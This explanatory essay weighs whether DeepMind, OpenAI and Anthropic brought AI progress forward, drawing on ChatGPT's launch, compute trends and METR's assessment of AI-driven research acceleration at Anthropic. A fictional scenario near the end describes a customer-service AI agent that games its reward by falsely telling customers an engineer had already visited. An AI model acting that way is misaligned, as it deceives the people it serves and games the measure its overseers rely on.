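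Hurrying brought OpenAI's first popular chatbot forward by at most three and a half months, since OpenAI could have waited and launched it with GPT-4, which came out on 14 March 2023. Anthropic can be responsible for only part of that, because OpenAI had other rivals and other reasons to hurry.

The consequences were much larger than OpenAI expected. According to Hao and Warzel, employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users in five days.

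Google's reaction is the best evidence that ChatGPT changed another company's behaviour. Google had demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released a general chatbot to the public. In December 2022, staff asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to CNBC, Dean answered that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose.

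That same month, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January the Times described Google's plans to unveil more than 20 new products that year, speed up internal reviews and "recalibrate" the amount of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. The company had the same technology before and after ChatGPT, and it changed its policy within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT is by far the most likely cause. Google planned to accept more risk as well as move faster.

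Pichai later suggested that the delay without ChatGPT would have been short. In 2025 he said that Google's chatbot had not yet been good enough, but that Google would probably have launched one a few months later. He has a reason to say this, since it makes Google look less slow. Google might also have launched cautiously and attracted less attention, giving its competitors less reason to panic.

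Investors reacted too. Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, which news reports put at $10 billion. Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2024) found that private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, while private investment in AI as a whole fell. ChatGPT probably caused much of that rise, but some of it had begun before ChatGPT's release. Stability AI, which was known for its image generator and had no special safety mission, raised about $100 million in October 2022.

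### Computing power and money

Progress in AI might have been just as fast without these actors if it mainly followed the growth of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the most advanced models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. This growth was already under way when DeepMind was a tiny start-up, and it did not obviously speed up when OpenAI or Anthropic arrived.

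Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth. Epoch found that the amount of computing a dollar could buy from graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. A developer with a fixed budget could have used about three times as much computing in 2024 as in 2020. The actual increase over four years, at four to five times a year, would be between 256 and 625 times. Better ways of using chips account for some of the difference, but most of it came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

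The growth in computing depended on how much people were willing to spend, which DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had worked hard to increase. DeepMind's AlphaGo used far more computing than most earlier systems, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 later set new standards for language models. A steady trend does not rule out the influence of particular laboratories, because a series of ambitious ones could have kept it going. Still, Google, Microsoft and Meta had the money and sold products that AI could improve, so they would have increased their spending eventually.

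By 2026 the leading companies could attract money without any idealistic backers. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of the year, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. If safety-motivated funders brought AI forward, most of their effect came much earlier, when a few million dollars could keep a laboratory running.

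### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, so that researchers can compare models that did not all take the same tests. Epoch estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch fitted several possible curves to past results on each of four measures of progress, and checked which curve best predicted results it had left out. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

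OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests. By the same logic as with GPT-3, o1 directly brought reasoning models forward by at most about four months. This again assumes that DeepSeek would have kept to the same schedule without o1, which had shown other developers that the approach worked.

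Epoch found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American models by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. AI would probably be more than seven months less advanced if the American laboratories had never existed, because Chinese developers have copied American methods and trained on the outputs of American models. A newcomer can catch up quickly when it has existing work to build on. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by early 2025 its models were competitive with the best.

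The lag is a better guide to what would happen if one leading laboratory disappeared today. The others already know the methods and have the computing power, so they would probably reach its current level within months. Anthropic or OpenAI therefore has less effect on when any one new model arrives than it did around 2020, unless one of them is pulling ahead of the others.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

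A laboratory could get well ahead of its competitors by using AI to speed up its own research. The best outside evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). These staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews.

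METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

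The estimated speedup also depends on the starting date chosen. When Anthropic made a similar calculation in April 2026, progress appeared to be 1.9 times faster if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times faster if it began with the next version, Opus 4.6. With so few models on each side of the starting date, one unusually good model can change the estimate a lot.

METR judged that, overall, progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast in October 2026 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. The result still surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

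Three unreleased models explain part of the surprise. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speedup of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models. People who looked only at released models would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving.

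METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that these could not account for how long it had lasted. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

At double speed, Anthropic makes an extra year of progress every year. If 80% of that extra progress comes from AI, AI contributes nearly ten months. With an overall speedup of 1.3, the contribution would be about three months, and with a speedup of 3, about 19 months. These figures describe the pace in October 2026. They would overstate AI's contribution to the whole previous year, because METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

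METR's estimate could be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, on which models may improve faster than on other tasks, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Faster automation of research could instead make the estimate too low. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders also have to trust METR's judgement more than they should. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

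Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that he defended the redactions by saying details of the speedup could give others "a road map" to go faster. If he is right, the secrecy limits how much Anthropic's methods speed up its rivals, but it also makes the company harder to check.

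METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. This matters because Anthropic has said it would take extra precautions before its models sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said it had not reached that point, but Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the investigation, thought it now seemed to have reached it.

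### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's own figures seem more dramatic. In 2026 it said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its systems, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code as in earlier years. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude's success rate on the hardest, least clearly defined coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of how much a model could speed up some training code, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026.

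Anthropic published these figures days after it filed to sell shares, and nobody outside the company has audited them. Its paper *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers may write longer programs when typing is no longer a burden, and they still have to decide what to build and wait for experiments to finish.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how the increase in code affected researchers' output. He assumed that each line was as useful as before and used standard economic models of how different kinds of work combine. Under all of them, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

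In a simple formula of this type, eight times as much code can produce a much smaller gain in research output. Suppose output is proportional to code^a × other work^(1 − a), where a is the importance of code. If a is a half, eight times as much code multiplies output by about 2.8. If a is a third, output doubles. If a is a third and only a quarter of the extra code is as useful as the old code, useful code rises to 2.75 times its original amount and output rises by only 40%.

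Anthropic's staff give still higher estimates. In informal polls, those using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

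### Whether Anthropic leads in self-improvement

Critics say Anthropic is leading the industry into recursive self-improvement. Shaya Zarkesh made this accusation after leaving the company, and the Center for AI Safety made it the focus of its petition. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed to signs that Anthropic was pushing ahead: an in-house chip design team, computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy internal spending on automating research, and Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.

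METR's report supports the claim that Anthropic is moving fast, but it cannot show that the company is ahead, because METR did not carry out the same investigation at OpenAI. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic also had not achieved full self-improvement. Its researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, and according to The Straits Times, Amodei said at the end of November that models could not yet build their successors without people.

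Coding tools offer a small test of how much Anthropic sped up AI development. Anthropic released Claude Code, which can edit and run programs on its own, in February 2025, and OpenAI released a similar tool in April. The short gap suggests that Anthropic had little direct effect on when this kind of tool arrived, although its success may have led OpenAI to invest more in coding afterwards.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which is different from comparing the world with and without Anthropic. If OpenAI would have automated its research on the same schedule anyway, removing Anthropic would delay the next generation of models very little. If competition from Anthropic led OpenAI and Google to start sooner, as Zarkesh believes, the delay could be much longer. To tell which is true, investigators would need records of when each company set its plans for automated research and what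 its leaders knew about the other companies.

### A world without the warnings

Another approach is to imagine in detail how history would have gone without these actors. One writer does this in a short work of fiction about a "quiet" route to AGI. In the story, Eliezer Yudkowsky never talks to Nick Bostrom, Demis Hassabis or Sam Altman, and leading scientists never worry about AI. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist.

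Deep learning still succeeds, but investment grows more slowly. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs develop language models as dull business software, and nobody talks about general intelligence. Companies do little training on human preferences because it is expensive and they can block offensive words instead. Many people first notice language models in 2025, when they take over back-office work.

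Companies treat each accident as a fault to fix. In one episode, a telecoms company rewards its AI agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no problem. The company apologises and buys better monitoring software, but nobody asks what a more capable agent might do with a badly chosen goal.

Then developers discover how well scaling works. Chips are better and more plentiful by then, so a model as large as GPT-4 costs only a few million dollars. By 2027 companies have built far more powerful models and immediately put them to work internally. AI has almost caught up with a fast timeline in our world, but there are few safety researchers, and developers aren't in the habit of testing for dangerous behaviour.

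The author says the story is not evidence, but it is useful because it separates two effects that people often assume go together. Safety-motivated actors could have brought chatbots forward by years and still have had little effect on when the most dangerous systems arrive. In that case, most of the lost time would be regained later, and their work would mainly have left more people prepared.

The ending depends heavily on the supply of chips. In the story, regulators push ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential chipmaking machines, into licensing its technology to chip companies such as Intel and TSMC, so chips become abundant before AI companies want them. Without that coincidence, the story is open to the same objection as the "hardware overhang" argument, which is that demand from AI companies creates much of the supply. Nvidia's annual sales to data centres, for example, roughly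 tripled to $47.5 billion in the first full financial year after ChatGPT's release. Slower early progress in AI could therefore have slowed later progress too.

The story also assumes that almost nobody would have thought of the danger independently, but Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and the mathematician I. J. Good described runaway self-improvement in machines in 1965. Someone would probably have taken up their ideas once language models became impressive. The writer may still be right that concern would have come later and had less influence inside companies.

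### How strong each piece of evidence is

| Evidence | Did these actors bring AI forward? | Strength | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google changed its plans within weeks of ChatGPT's release | For | Strong | Google might have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway |
| OpenAI hurried ChatGPT partly because it feared rival chatbots | For | Moderate | The sources are anonymous, and OpenAI also wanted feedback |
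| Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023 | For | Moderate | Interest was already growing in 2022 |
| DeepMind and AI21 Labs built very large models after seeing GPT-3 | For | Moderate | Nvidia and Microsoft were already scaling up |
| DeepMind finished a larger model within 14 months of GPT-3 | Against a long direct effect | Moderate | OpenAI's work influenced DeepMind |
| Training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010 | Against | Weak to moderate | These laboratories helped to sustain the growth |
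| Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months | Against a large effect from any one laboratory today | Weak to moderate | Chinese developers copy American methods |
| METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before | Undecided | Moderate evidence of speed, weak evidence of counterfactual impact | It compares Anthropic only with its own past |
| Anthropic says its engineers add eight times as much code | Undecided | Weak | Nobody has audited the figure, and more code does not mean equally more progress |
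| In the "quiet" scenario, AI starts later but catches up by 2027 | Undecided | None as evidence | It is fiction, and the result depends on an early surplus of chips |
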